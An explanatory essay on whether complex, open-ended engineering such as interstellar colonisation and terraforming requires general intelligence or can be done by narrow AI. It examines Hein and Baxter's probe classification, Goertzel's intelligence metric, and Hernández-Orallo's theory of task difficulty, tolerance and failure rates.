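# Do complex, open-ended engineering tasks require general intelligence, or can narrow AI accomplish them?

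## Where the question comes from and what it asks

Whether complex engineering work requires general intelligence is an open question in the theory of artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers hold that a set of specialised systems can carry out any engineering project whose tasks someone can list. Others hold that a project in unpredictable surroundings, where failure is barely tolerable, needs general abilities, such as planning or inductive reasoning, that serve many different tasks. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), by Andreas Hein of the Initiative for Interstellar Studies and the novelist Stephen Baxter, raised the question in a study of spacecraft that would have to work at other stars without help from Earth. It appeared in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* in 2019. The dispute also concerns ordinary features of engineering work, and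 a good part of it depends on the meaning of a few words that people use loosely.

### Narrow, general and open-ended

A narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task, or for a fixed and known set of tasks. Narrow systems can still be complex. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement by researchers on what the field should study, counts self-driving cars as narrow. A general-purpose system is one that people can use for many kinds of task without rebuilding it for each. Chat assistants that run on language models are the familiar example. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for policymakers, warns against confusing general-purpose systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI). It counts an AI as general-purpose even if its many distinct tasks all lie within one field, such as structural biology.

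Hein and Baxter define AGI as AI that does a broad range of cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems examined in 2025 fail this standard because their abilities are uneven, with strong knowledge but weak long-term memory storage. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the educated adult as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. A claim that a project needs AGI therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

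A bounded task set is a collection of tasks that someone can list and specify before building the system. For example, a circuit-board assembly line places given components at given coordinates, solders them, and rejects any board with a joint outside tolerance. An open-ended task has subtasks or success conditions that are partly unknown at the start. Suppose the cellar of an old house floods every spring and the owner wants it to stop. The cause may be a cracked drain, a rising water table or the neighbour's new driveway, and an engineer finds out what the job involves largely by doing it. What counts as success is also unclear at first, since a pump that keeps the floor dry may leave the foundations wet.

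The line between the two kinds of work can move. In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, gives the example of an open-ended task in which a robot enters an unfamiliar house, finds the coffee machine, works out what the buttons do, and finds the coffee. MIRI also notes that an AI scientist of the 1960s might well have taken a driverless car as a sign that AGI had arrived, yet Google built one using what MIRI calls "cheats", such as precise maps of almost every road in the country. The mapmakers had already worked out much of what the car would otherwise have had to discover. A lot of engineering consists of reducing the unknowns in advance like this, and the case for narrow AI depends on how far that approach can be extended.

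### Four probes and eleven tasks

Interstellar probes could rely on human help far less than present-day probes do. Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, had already identified deep space as a place where the craft must act autonomously. Present-day probes get by with limited AI because mission control can help them. A probe with a navigation fault enters safe mode, and a Mars rover stops at an unexpected obstacle; both then wait for instructions. A probe at Alpha Centauri would wait years for each reply, and people could survey its destination beforehand only by telescope.

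Hein and Baxter sort such craft by purpose. An Explorer studies a star system whose properties are already known, following a science programme that people set before launch, and makes spare parts from stored designs. A Philosopher sets its own programme. It observes something unexpected, forms and tests hypotheses, and may build sub-probes or copies of itself from local material. A Founder reshapes its surroundings by building habitats for humans and perhaps altering a whole planet to suit them (terraforming). In one version, it also raises the first generation of colonists from frozen embryos or stored genetic data, with no adult human present. An Ambassador conducts first contact with an extraterrestrial intelligence, under instructions not to harm the other party and to keep humanity safe.

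They then list eleven tasks and mark which probe has to do which. Grouped by the probes that share them, the tasks are these:

| Tasks | Explorer | Philosopher | Founder | Ambassador |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition; signal pattern recognition | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Devising scientific hypotheses; testing hypotheses | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Identifying resources; conceiving designs; processing resources; construction; verification, validation and testing | no | no | yes | no |
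| Universal translation; conversation | no | no | no | yes |
| Number of tasks | 2 | 4 | 9 | 6 |

The counts are a poor guide to difficulty because the entries differ enormously in size. Programs could already recognise images in 2018, while "construction" covers a whole industry. The list also omits tasks that Hein and Baxter describe elsewhere in the same paper. Their Explorer has to correct its course, deal with faults, manage a complicated arrival at a double star and coordinate its sub-probes, but the table has no entry for any of these. Their Founder needs sophisticated social interaction with children if it raises them, but only the Ambassador is marked as needing conversation. The table is only a rough sketch, but Hein and Baxter were free to choose the entries and still missed several tasks they had identified themselves, which is weak evidence that such tasks are hard to list.

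### Surprise and failure

Hein and Baxter argue for general abilities in part of one paragraph about the Founder. They think near-term technology for asteroid mining can probably handle mining, processing the material and building truss structures, but doing the same in a largely unknown environment seems to them much more difficult. What is being built also matters, because unexpected phenomena emerge in a complex system and resolving them takes improvisation and creativity. Terraforming is enormously complex and only partly predictable, and it can probably tolerate only limited failure. They conclude that space colonies and terraforming require "a broad range of capabilities at similar or superior levels to humans".

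These premises support different requirements. Unexpected phenomena are a reason to want a system that copes with events outside its specification. A low tolerance for failure is a reason to want a system that does each task reliably, which a very dependable specialist might do. The premises support a need for a broad range of capabilities only if the surprises will also be of many kinds, such as fungus in the air ducts, a crack in the hull, or a quarrel among the colonists. That is plausible for a habitat and more so for a planet. In their description of the Founder, Hein and Baxter say they expect a habitat to involve a much greater breadth of tasks than a Philosopher's mission, and more safety-critical ones, but they give no case or measurement to support this.

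### A metric that adds up rewards

One might hope that their formal apparatus would close the gap. It descends from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The expected total of the rewards, which cannot exceed 1, measures how well the agent does in that environment. Legg and Hutter add up these totals over all computable environments of this kind, giving more weight to those that a short program can describe. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, separated goals from environments and let the analyst choose the weights for both. He called the result pragmatic general intelligence. Slightly simplified, as Hein and Baxter use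 it, it reads:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · V(π, μ, g, T)

Here π is the agent, μ an environment, g a goal, and T the time span for judging the agent. V is the expected reward, ν(μ) the weight of the environment, and γ(g, μ) the weight of the goal in that environment. The sum runs over all combinations of environment, goal and time span.

Hein and Baxter illustrate the formula with two agents in a single environment. One has an expected reward of 0.2 on each of two goals, and the other has an expected reward of 0.4 on one goal, so both score 0.4. They infer that the metric takes account of both breadth and specificity. Both do affect the score, but the score alone cannot distinguish an agent that handles more goals from one that does better on fewer.

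Their example leaves out the weights, but adding them does not help. With a weight of one half on each goal, both agents still score 0.2. With 0.7 on the specialist's goal and 0.3 on the other, the specialist leads by 0.28 to 0.2. With those weights swapped, it trails by 0.12 to 0.2. The ranking depends on which goal has more weight, not on how evenly an agent performs across the goals. This is a serious defect when the task is to build a habitat. If the goals are an airtight hull and a working air supply, a machine that excels at hulls but cannot supply air fails to make the habitat livable, however high its total score.

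In the abstract of his 2010 paper, which Hein and Baxter cite, Goertzel announces a separate measure of the "degree of generality" to distinguish general AI from narrow AI. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, defines such a measure, which he calls "intellectual breadth" and describes as largely orthogonal to capability. To calculate it, one divides the agent's success in each context by the computing resources used, applies the weights, and scales the results so that they add up to 1. The agent's breadth is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. In the example, with equal weights and equal resource use, the two-goal agent has shares of one half and one half, which give an entropy of one bit, while the specialist has shares of 1 and 0, which give an entropy of zero. Breadth therefore distinguishes the two agents,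 which had tied on the sum. But an agent that scores only 0.01 on both goals also has a breadth of one bit, so one needs both figures, and Hein and Baxter use only the sum.

Newer scores have the same problem. *A Definition of AGI* gives ten areas of cognition equal weight, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that this lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. It proposes a family of averages with an adjustable parameter. Setting the parameter to 1 gives the ordinary mean, and lower values penalise imbalance more heavily.

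Hein and Baxter also use the metric to state their paper's only formal result about the limits of a narrow system. They imagine the Explorer with a pre-trained deep-learning program for recognising features and a genetic algorithm, a search method that breeds and selects candidate solutions, for ordering its tasks. As the environments it meets grow less like those of the solar system, its pragmatic general intelligence goes to 0. They write this as a limit, but its content comes from the two sentences just before it. They "claim" that the reward is close to 0 whenever the environment does not resemble the test data, and they "assume" that any environment sufficiently unlike the solar system's has this effect. The equation adds only that a weighted sum is near 0 when every term is near 0.

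They may well be right about the deep learning of 2018. But they do not specify how to measure similarity between environments or how fast the reward falls as similarity declines, and a mission planner would want to know that rate. A program could lose a tenth of its reward at Alpha Centauri or all of it, and both results are consistent with a reward that approaches 0 as similarity declines, so only experiments can show which would happen.

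In a more instructive example, Hein and Baxter give the Explorer a 3D printer, which lets the probe take more actions, such as making a larger aperture for its telescope. But the new part could also shift the centre of mass, raise fuel consumption and shorten the mission, so the probe with more options may end up with the lower score. The example suggests that extra actions help a system only to the extent that it can foresee their consequences. For a Philosopher, Hein and Baxter consider programs that can rewrite themselves, including a "design Gödel machine" that would devise new equipment on the spot.

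Ranking the Founder at or above the Philosopher is also an assumption. Hein and Baxter call it reasonable because the Founder has more goals and its rewards come close to 1 only if it meets strict safety conditions. But strict conditions make a reward harder to earn, so they lower any given system's score. The inequality describes how good a Founder would have to be, but gives no reason to think that only one kind of AI could be that good.

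### "Do we need an AGI?"

Under this heading, Hein and Baxter answer briefly that most applications need no AGI, because their objectives relate to specific tasks that narrow but high-performance AI could in principle accomplish. They refer to José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who gave a formal account of tasks and their difficulty in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) and later work. They add that general abilities would be necessary if individual tasks, such as the Founder's, required them.

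Both camps accept that general abilities are necessary if the tasks require them, so the condition settles very little. A defender of narrow AI would deny that any properly listed task requires them. The case therefore depends on showing that the tasks in the Founder example do, and the only argument in the paper that could show this is the one from surprise and failure.

That argument implies a stronger requirement than the direct answer does. It concludes that a broad range of capabilities at human level or above is needed. Hein and Baxter define AGI in almost the same words, as an AI that does a broad range of cognitive tasks at human level or above. By their own definition, then, colonies and terraforming require either AGI or several machines that together have the same competence, though they do not say which.

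Their engineering estimates make the tension clearer, because three of their four probes carry hardware on the scale of a human-level AI, even though the paper holds that AGI is unnecessary for most applications. For a generic probe, they assume an AI at or above human level that needs as much computing as the simulation of a human brain. For the years 2050 to 2060, this comes to about 40 tons of computers, 100 tons of solar cells, 100 tons of radiators and 20 tons of other equipment. They estimate the power demand at dozens to hundreds of megawatts for the Philosopher, the Founder and the Ambassador, and lower for a less sophisticated AI such as the Explorer's. They call the estimate conservative, and it may be a precaution, but it shows that a need for general intelligence could add hundreds of tons to a probe.

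### Three questions in one

Much of the trouble comes from treating as one question what are really three:

1. Does the project need many abilities?
2. Must one system hold them all?
3. Must the abilities extend to tasks that nobody listed?

A Founder needs many abilities, but so does building an ordinary house. A building firm doesn't look for one person who can do everything; it has different people survey the site, calculate the loads and wire the kitchen. Specialists can complete a project that needs many abilities, provided that someone divides the work sensibly and notices when the parts don't fit together.

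Whether one system should hold all the abilities depends partly on resources and efficiency. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* doubts that finite resources could ever produce a system that has a broad range of abilities and is at least as good as humans at all of them. According to *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence* (2018), a narrow solution can be more efficient while conditions stay within its scope, but a general algorithm is more efficient for a system that must deal with a very large number of environments. The paper also describes general intelligence as the procedure that discovers and builds narrow solutions. If so, a specialised factory machine and the engineers who designed it are parts of one process, and narrow AI did the job only if the engineers' work is not counted. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, observes that a human typically has to reprogram or reconfigure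 a narrow system after a small change in context or specification. An engineer can do this in a factory, but a system at Alpha Centauri would be too far away for such help and would have to carry the general ability on board or do without it.

Hein and Baxter's contrast between narrow AI and AGI also omits the systems in between. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a range from specialised agents to ones that move between domains. They divide this range into five levels, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes. An agent at the fourth level operates across most domains of human cognitive work, and one at the fifth operates across all of them. A general-purpose system could do hundreds of kinds of task but perform well below people on many of them, which would make it neither narrow nor an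 AGI. So even if complex engineering tasks do not require AGI, narrow AI may not be enough for them.

Handling unlisted tasks is a separate matter, because a system can have a very long list of skills and no way to acquire another. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet considers tests of task skill appropriate for systems that face only known unknowns, but says that systems that must handle unknown unknowns need a test of their general abilities. The circuit-board line faces known unknowns, because its designers know that a component may arrive crooked and roughly by how much. The flooded cellar and the colony involve unknown unknowns. Goertzel's formula is of little use for these, since the analyst has to supply the weights and can't assign one to a goal nobody has thought of.

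Naming a task also doesn't set its limits, so specialised programs may not be enough even for a short list of tasks. Hein and Baxter list only four for the Philosopher, fewer than half as many as for the Founder, but one of them is to devise scientific hypotheses. Anyone who could specify in advance which hypotheses to devise, and what would make one good, would have little reason to send the probe.

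## Theory: Hernández-Orallo on tasks, tolerance and difficulty

Whether a specialised machine can do a job depends partly on how good the result has to be. Hein and Baxter's metric has no pass mark, but Hernández-Orallo, whom they cite, makes one central to his account of tasks.

### Testing tasks and testing abilities

Hein and Baxter cite Hernández-Orallo's *Evaluation in Artificial Intelligence* (2016, in print 2017), which contrasts two ways to test AI systems. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system performs the task its makers built it for. For example, one could test an assembly line by counting the bad joints on a thousand circuit boards. Ability-oriented evaluation characterises a system by its cognitive abilities, much as one might give a young engineer an unfamiliar kind of fault to see how quickly she learns to trace it.

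In *AI Evaluation*, an earlier version of the article, Hernández-Orallo (2014) recommends task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems, because their goals are clear and the definition of the task provides a measure of performance. He recommends ability-oriented evaluation for general systems, because they are meant for problems they have never faced before, and what they can learn to do matters more than what they already do. He considers both kinds of system useful. Specialised programs solve their tasks without being intelligent, and he counts this among the reasons for AI's success, since such programs work more predictably than people.

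He also thinks that a test of a specialised system actually tests the researchers behind it, who usually put a lot of knowledge about the task into the program. On this view, the team behind the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov with the help of a powerful machine. A Mars rover's navigation system may share techniques with a driverless car, but somebody had to turn those techniques into an extremely specialised application.

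Ability-oriented tests are harder to construct, partly because intelligence tests for humans can't simply be reused for machines. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* mentions a program that passed some of these tests with a few ready-made rules for common kinds of series. Continuing a series correctly is some evidence of a broader ability in a person, but it wasn't in this program. It is also unclear which abilities to test for, though Hernández-Orallo proposes a list of 14 in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*.

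More recent work on evaluation keeps this distinction. An average benchmark score is useful if the test resembles the conditions of use, but the ADeLe Team's *ADELE technical blog* points out that this no longer holds for general-purpose systems, which people apply to a growing range of tasks. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, adds that information about a system's abilities is relevant to how it is likely to behave outside controlled conditions or when things go wrong.

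This distinction concerns which test suits which system. An engineer with a project needs to know which system suits the project, and to work that out, they also need an account of what tasks demand.

### Tasks, policies and tolerance

Hernández-Orallo gives such an account in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*. A task is a process that exchanges observations and actions with a system within a time limit, and each run is a trial. Most of his tasks involve chance, so trials differ. For example, a maze task generates a new maze each time. A policy is the procedure by which the system acts, formally a computer program. The expected result of policy π on task μ is R(π, μ), which lies between 0 and 1.

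The result of a trial need not be the sum of the rewards collected during it, as it is in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. In a maze, one agent may walk straight to the exit without any reward, while another collects rewards at every corner and never gets out. Rewards during a trial can help an agent find a solution, but they don't measure whether it has found one.

The next step is to set a tolerance, ε, and to accept any policy whose expected result comes within ε of a perfect 1:

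A(μ, ε) = {π : R(π, μ) ≥ 1 − ε}

At ε = 0.1, for example, a policy needs an expected result of at least 0.9. Without such a threshold, one can't say how hard most tasks are. The difficulty of Pac-Man depends on how many points the player has to score. Setting a separate threshold for each task also prevents a good hull from making up for a missing air supply, as it could in the metric that adds up rewards.

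### A program that never counts

Psychologists have tested many animals, from salamanders to elephants, on whether they can judge which of two quantities is smaller or larger. A bottlenose dolphin called Talon earned a reward for choosing the smaller. Hernández-Orallo turns this test into a formal task with two panels. Each panel is a four-by-four grid of cells holding between 1 and 16 dots, and the two numbers always differ. Each dot has a random diameter between a fifth of a cell's width and the full width. Choosing the panel with fewer dots scores 1 and choosing the other scores 0.

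A program that recognises the dots and counts them is fairly easy to write, and it solves the task perfectly. Hernández-Orallo also tries a program that never counts. It picks random points on each panel, checks what share of them fall on a dot, and chooses the panel with the smaller share. In effect, it estimates which panel is less dark. Its score depends on the number of points that it samples on each panel:

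| Policy | Expected result | At ε = 0.2 | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 random point | 0.575 | fails | fails |
| 10 random points | 0.746 | fails | fails |
| 50 random points | 0.8495 | passes | fails |
| 100 random points | 0.8675 | passes | fails |
| Recognising and counting the dots | 1 | passes | passes |

A tolerance of 0.2 is realistic, since many animal studies treat a success rate of 80% as mastery. Two of the policies that never count meet this standard, but none of them passes at a tolerance of 0.1.

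Hernández-Orallo gives no scores for more than 100 points. Sampling more points would raise the score only up to a limit, because three large dots can cover more area than five small ones. That limit is about 0.90, according to a rough calculation from the dot sizes that treats the total dark area as normally distributed. The shortcut is therefore borderline at ε = 0.1 and fails at ε = 0.05 however many points it samples.

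So a stricter tolerance can rule out a shortcut. Darkness usually correlates with the number of dots, and a policy that relies on it is good enough until the required success rate is higher than that correlation can support. This gives some support to Hein and Baxter's view that a low tolerance for failure demands more of a system. But the program that replaces the shortcut only counts dots, so it is just as narrow.

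In this small example, everyone knows in advance that counting is the answer. When nobody knows the rule that should replace the shortcut, someone or something has to find it, and Hernández-Orallo defines difficulty by the effort this takes.

### Difficulty as the effort of finding a policy

His basic formula for the difficulty of a task is:

Kt(μ) = min [L(π) + log₂ S(π, μ)], over all π in A(μ, ε)

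L is the program's length in bits, and S is the expected number of computational steps it takes in a trial. One computes the sum for every acceptable policy and takes the smallest.

The formula comes from a search method that the mathematician Leonid Levin described in 1973. Someone who knows nothing about a task can try programs, starting with the shortest. By the time they reach a program of L bits, they will have tried about 2^L programs. If each runs for S steps, the search has taken about 2^L × S steps, and the binary logarithm of that number is L + log₂ S. For a 10-bit program that runs for 200 steps, this is about 10 + 7.6, or 17.6. Each additional unit of difficulty doubles the work, whether the program is one bit longer or runs for twice as long.

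Under this definition, a stricter tolerance can never make a task easier, because it only removes policies from the set over which one takes the minimum. When ε falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the difficulty of the dot task changes from that of a simple sampling program to that of a program that avoids errors caused by the dots' varying sizes, such as one that counts the dots.

Difficulty in this sense belongs to the solution and may have little to do with how complex the environment is. In the 1990s Hernández-Orallo helped to design the C-test, in which people continue series of letters. There the complexity of the problem and of the solution coincide, because the program that generates a series is also the answer. The two can differ once a system has to act. Hernández-Orallo (2014) observes in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* that very complex environments can have very simple acceptable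 policies. For example, the weather is complex, but a thermostat keeps a house warm through most of it with one short rule. Hein and Baxter's remark that terraforming is enormously complex therefore doesn't show by itself that the policy for it has to be complex too. One would also need to know that simple policies fail at the tolerance in question.

The definition also makes it easy for narrow AI to count as able to do a task "in principle". If an acceptable program exists for a listed task, engineers could install it in a machine that does nothing else. That machine would be narrow by the usual definition, even if the program did a lot of planning and reasoning. In practice, the two camps differ on how hard the program is to find and who has to find it. Engineers can search before launch, or the system can search after it arrives. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* notes that a system can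 also receive a policy by transmission, in which case only the policy's length matters, because the sender has already done the searching. Present-day space missions get much of their competence this way, through software that engineers on Earth write and send up.

### The cost of checking

A search has to stop at some point, and for that the searcher must know that a policy is good enough. If results vary by chance, one trial is not enough to tell. A coin can come up heads four times in a row, and a bad policy can have a good afternoon. Hernández-Orallo therefore adds the number of trials, B, that it takes to confirm that a policy passes. If the best possible result is 1, he estimates it as:

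B = z² · Var(R) / (R − (1 − ε))²

Here Var(R) is the variance of the results, and z depends on the desired confidence (about 1.96 for 95%). The denominator is the square of the margin by which the policy clears the threshold, so halving the margin quadruples the number of trials. The full difficulty of a task is the minimum of L + log₂ S + log₂ B.

For the dot task at ε = 0.2, the formula gives about 200 trials for the policy with 50 points and about 100 for the policy with 100 points, which has the larger margin. Each trial of the 100-point policy takes roughly twice as many steps, so checking either policy takes about the same number of steps in total. The 50-point policy saves steps only once it is in regular use.

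Some of Hernández-Orallo's own illustrations show larger effects. He takes two policies that are both 10 bits long and take 200 steps, and sets the threshold at 0.5. If the policy always scores 1, four trials are enough and the difficulty is 19.6. If it always scores 0.51, it takes 93 trials and the difficulty is 24.2, about 23 times as much work. Even a policy that always scores 1 needs more trials when the threshold is stricter, from 2 at a threshold of 0.3 to 197 at 0.99. He starts each count with two invented results, a 0 and a 1, so that a lucky streak doesn't end the test too soon. Rare successes also take more trials to confirm. At a threshold of 0.009, a policy that scores 1 in one trial out of a hundred takes about 7,600 trials, against 649 for a policy that scores 0.01 every time.

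At a tolerance of exactly 0, no number of trials is enough to show that a policy meets the requirement on a task that involves chance. The average result can't exceed 1, so it can never clear a threshold of 1 by any margin, and a policy may still fail after a million successes. Perfection therefore requires another kind of evidence. In his work on evaluation, Hernández-Orallo describes white-box assessment, which analyses a program's code instead of observing its behaviour. Computer scientists have done this for the board game draughts, for which they have an algorithm that provably plays perfectly. He warns that the method becomes difficult or impossible as systems grow more complex. Strict requirements may therefore favour narrow AI, at least where the program is short enough to analyse, because an engineer can prove things about it that nobody can prove about a general-purpose system.

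### Putting tasks together

Hernández-Orallo combines two tasks into what he calls a composition, written αμ₁ ⊕ (1 − α)μ₂. On each trial, the system gets task μ₁ with probability α and task μ₂ otherwise. For example, a robot that inspects a weld on some days and a rubber seal on others faces a composition.

At a loose tolerance, a system can pass such a test while doing poorly on one of its two tasks. If the robot scores 0.8 on welds and 0.4 on seals, and both are equally likely, its expected result is 0.6. If nine trials in ten are welds, its expected result is 0.76, which is acceptable at ε = 0.25. As the tolerance shrinks, the system has to do well on both tasks, and at a tolerance of 0 their relative frequency no longer matters as long as both occur.

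The same mechanism operates inside a single task. Hernández-Orallo describes the difficulty of an instance as a kind of rareness. A policy for a loose tolerance can ignore an instance that doesn't fit the pattern of the rest. Only a strict tolerance forces the searcher to accommodate it, which takes a longer or slower program. This is the closest the theory comes to explaining why a low tolerance for failure might lead to broader competence.

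An engineering project is rarely a composition in this sense, because its stages follow one another and must all succeed, rather than being chosen at random. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* notes that such a sequence is very different from a composition and may allow a separate search for each part. A composition is a better model of the work of a maintenance crew, which handles faults as they arise.

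One can use compositions to define when one task includes another. Task μ₁ covers task μ₂ if an optimal policy for μ₁ also works for μ₂, and two tasks that cover each other are equivalent. If μ₁ covers μ₂, then at a tolerance of 0 their composition is no more difficult than μ₁ alone. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of addition, split into sums of the form 0 + x and all other sums. The sums with 0 are trivial by themselves, but removing them doesn't make the rest easier, and a program that handles the rest also handles them.

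He also suggests defining the distance between two tasks as twice the difficulty of their even composition, minus the difficulty of each task. Suppose one task has a difficulty of 20 and the other 15. If the harder task covers the easier one, the composition has a difficulty of 20 and the distance is 5. If they have nothing in common, so that the combined policy is little more than two programs side by side, the composition's difficulty and the distance are both about 35.

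A long list of tasks may thus be little harder than a short one, if a few entries cover the others. Task descriptions are a poor guide to this overlap. Hernández-Orallo says that one policy can solve tasks with very different descriptions, while tasks described in very similar terms can need very different policies. A system that faces several tasks must also recognise which one it is dealing with, and this can take a lot of extra effort when two tasks look alike. Hein and Baxter's task counts do not measure the overlap between tasks or the effort needed to tell them apart.

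### Whether one task covers the others

Coverage gives us a way to say what a general ability would be. In people, performance on a good selection of arithmetic problems helps predict performance on other arithmetic problems. Hernández-Orallo asks whether some inductive reasoning task likewise covers all other purely inductive tasks, and whether, at the limit, there is a task that is useful for every other, which is how psychologists think of general intelligence. He leaves both questions open and allows that the breadth of a task may not be a meaningful notion.

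If such a task existed, it would greatly strengthen the case for general intelligence in engineering, because a system that mastered it would need little extra effort for each new job. Otherwise, a system would have to learn each new job almost from scratch, and a general-purpose system could be no more than a large collection of specialist systems.

He does give a reason why a general policy may be the best choice for very large tasks with many trials. Such a policy could go through all possible programs, try each on as many trials as necessary, and then use the best one it has found. Its instructions are short and the same for every task. The search takes an enormous amount of work, but if the number of trials is unlimited, the average work per trial falls towards that of the program it ends up with. On his definition, the general search can then beat a policy written specially for the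 task.

Hernández-Orallo reasons through 14 example tasks, without running any programs, and suggests that this general search would do best on four of them: the dot task, a test of visual patterns, Pac-Man, and translation from English to Spanish. For the others, including addition and simple imitation, a specific policy is short enough to do better than the search. Even in the four cases, the search ends by running a specialised program it has found. This fits the view in *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence* that general intelligence is what discovers narrow solutions.

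The search is too slow to use in this raw form. If the shortest acceptable program were 100 bits long, about the size of a twelve-letter word, there would be some 10^30 candidates, and testing a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Hernández-Orallo says that the policy has little practical use and that a system which learns from earlier trials can do much better than a blind search. He adds that when the number of trials is finite, the system has to balance the effort of looking for a better policy against the benefit of using the one it has.

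Hernández-Orallo argues that the no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out general methods. According to these theorems, no method does better than any other on average over all possible problems, but he says they hold only under particular assumptions, roughly that every problem is as likely as its opposite. Real problems come from physical processes and living creatures, which produce regularities, so a method that looks for regularities can have an advantage. This doesn't show that any practical general method is good enough for engineering.

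For work that happens only once, however, the theory seems to favour specialised systems. Hernández-Orallo writes that if a task has a single trial and gives no rewards along the way, the system "must be necessarily predefined and specialised for that task". It has no earlier attempt to learn from and gets no feedback during the current one. He adds that most AI applications are of this kind. A Founder gets one planet, so on a quick reading it would have to be a specialist.

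But large engineering projects seldom meet the second condition. A builder who hears a hiss while pressurising a module gets useful feedback, even though the whole habitat is still on its first trial. Hernández-Orallo points out that ordinary observations can guide a system just as rewards can. A system defined in advance by its makers can also search for a solution during the trial. In his list, the best policy for continuing a series of letters is to search through possible patterns, even in a single trial, because the given letters contain the evidence the system needs. The remark therefore applies to single attempts without useful feedback. One-off projects differ in how much feedback they give and whether it comes before the damage is done.

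### Where the theory runs out

Difficulty is very hard to calculate. The formula requires the best acceptable policy, and finding that policy is usually the hardest part, so one can generally say how difficult a project was only after somebody has solved it. Any known acceptable policy puts an upper limit on a task's difficulty, so a defender of narrow AI can make progress by exhibiting a specialised system that works. To prove that a task needs more than that, an opponent would have to show that no simple specialised policy exists, and nobody knows how to begin doing that for a task like terraforming.

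The result also depends on the reference machine, the computer and programming language used to measure program length. A language with a built-in command for counting shapes would make the counting policy for the dot task very short, perhaps shorter than the policy that samples points. Hernández-Orallo notes that the choice of machine matters less when the lengths are large. In practice, the reference machine includes every tool and library that engineers already have, so a task's difficulty can fall over the years even if the task stays the same.

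In the interview *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo*, Hernández-Orallo tells Barbara Steffen that difficulty is "subjective to a point". Making a cup of coffee is easy for people and hard for machines, and the reverse may be true of complex integrals. Within a single task, however, the same instances are often hard for different systems. Humans and language models, for example, both fail more often at addition as the numbers get longer. One can then describe an ability by the level of difficulty a system can handle, such as sums of up to five digits in ten seconds, without knowing which sums it will meet. He considers a notion of difficulty indispensable for defining generality, and later worked on metrics of generality with this in mind.

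For engineering, the most serious limitation is that R is an average. At ε = 0.01, a policy is acceptable whether it scores 0.99 on every trial or scores 1 on 99 trials out of 100 and 0 on the other. If a score of 0 means that the habitat loses its air, the second policy gives the colony about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred trials. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that an acceptable policy can go terribly wrong in a few instances, and says that another statistic could replace the mean. His work on evaluation describes a worst-case score, the lowest expected result across a set of tasks. This would expose the robot that neglects the seals. But it still averages over chance within each task, so a policy that lets the air out once in a hundred trials would still score 0.99.

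## Theory: what unpredictability and low tolerance for failure demand

Hein and Baxter's second condition, a low tolerance for failure, is easier to analyse than their first, unpredictable surroundings, because simple arithmetic shows much of what it requires.

### Rare cases

A policy that succeeds on every ordinary trial and fails on the 1% that are rare is acceptable at a tolerance of ε = 0.01 but not at ε = 0.001. To meet the stricter tolerance, it has to succeed on at least nine in ten of the rare trials.

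If the rare trials are all alike, one extra routine may be enough, and the system stays as narrow as before. The demand grows when the same 1% contains many kinds of trouble. The table shows how many kinds a policy can ignore completely, if all are equally frequent and it never fails at anything else:

| Kinds of trouble in the rare 1% | Can ignore at ε = 0.01 | Can ignore at ε = 0.001 | Can ignore at ε = 0.0001 |
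|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

In the last row, an engineer who tightens the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 has to provide for 900 more kinds of trouble. A low tolerance for failure can therefore require breadth, but we can't tell how much from the tolerance alone. A lift and a hospital may both have to work 999 times in 1,000, yet far more kinds of things can go wrong in a hospital.

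A low tolerance for failure by itself requires a long list of routines, but a system with 900 extra routines is still narrow if someone can write all of them in advance.

### Long chains of steps

Most projects consist of many steps, so even a small failure rate per step can make the whole project likely to fail. If each of 100 independent steps succeeds 99% of the time and a single failure ruins the project, the chance of finishing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance is about one half for 69 steps and 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. To finish 100 steps 99% of the time, a system can fail at each step only about once in 10,000 attempts.

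In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues propose a measure of tasks that behaves in the same way. It is the share of all possible action sequences that complete a task, which is the chance that someone acting at random would succeed. When one task follows another, the shares multiply.

The 37% depends on the steps being independent. If all the failures come from one hidden flaw that ruins one project in a hundred from start to finish, 99% of projects succeed, although each step still has a failure rate of 1%. It also depends on nobody noticing and correcting mistakes. Suppose an inspector catches some of the faulty steps and every repair works:

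| Faults the inspector catches | Failure rate per step after repair | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 61% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% |

Inspection helps less when repairs sometimes fail. If the inspector catches 90% of faults and 90% of repairs work, the project succeeds about 83% of the time. Still, a mediocre worker with a good inspector can succeed more often than a good worker without one.

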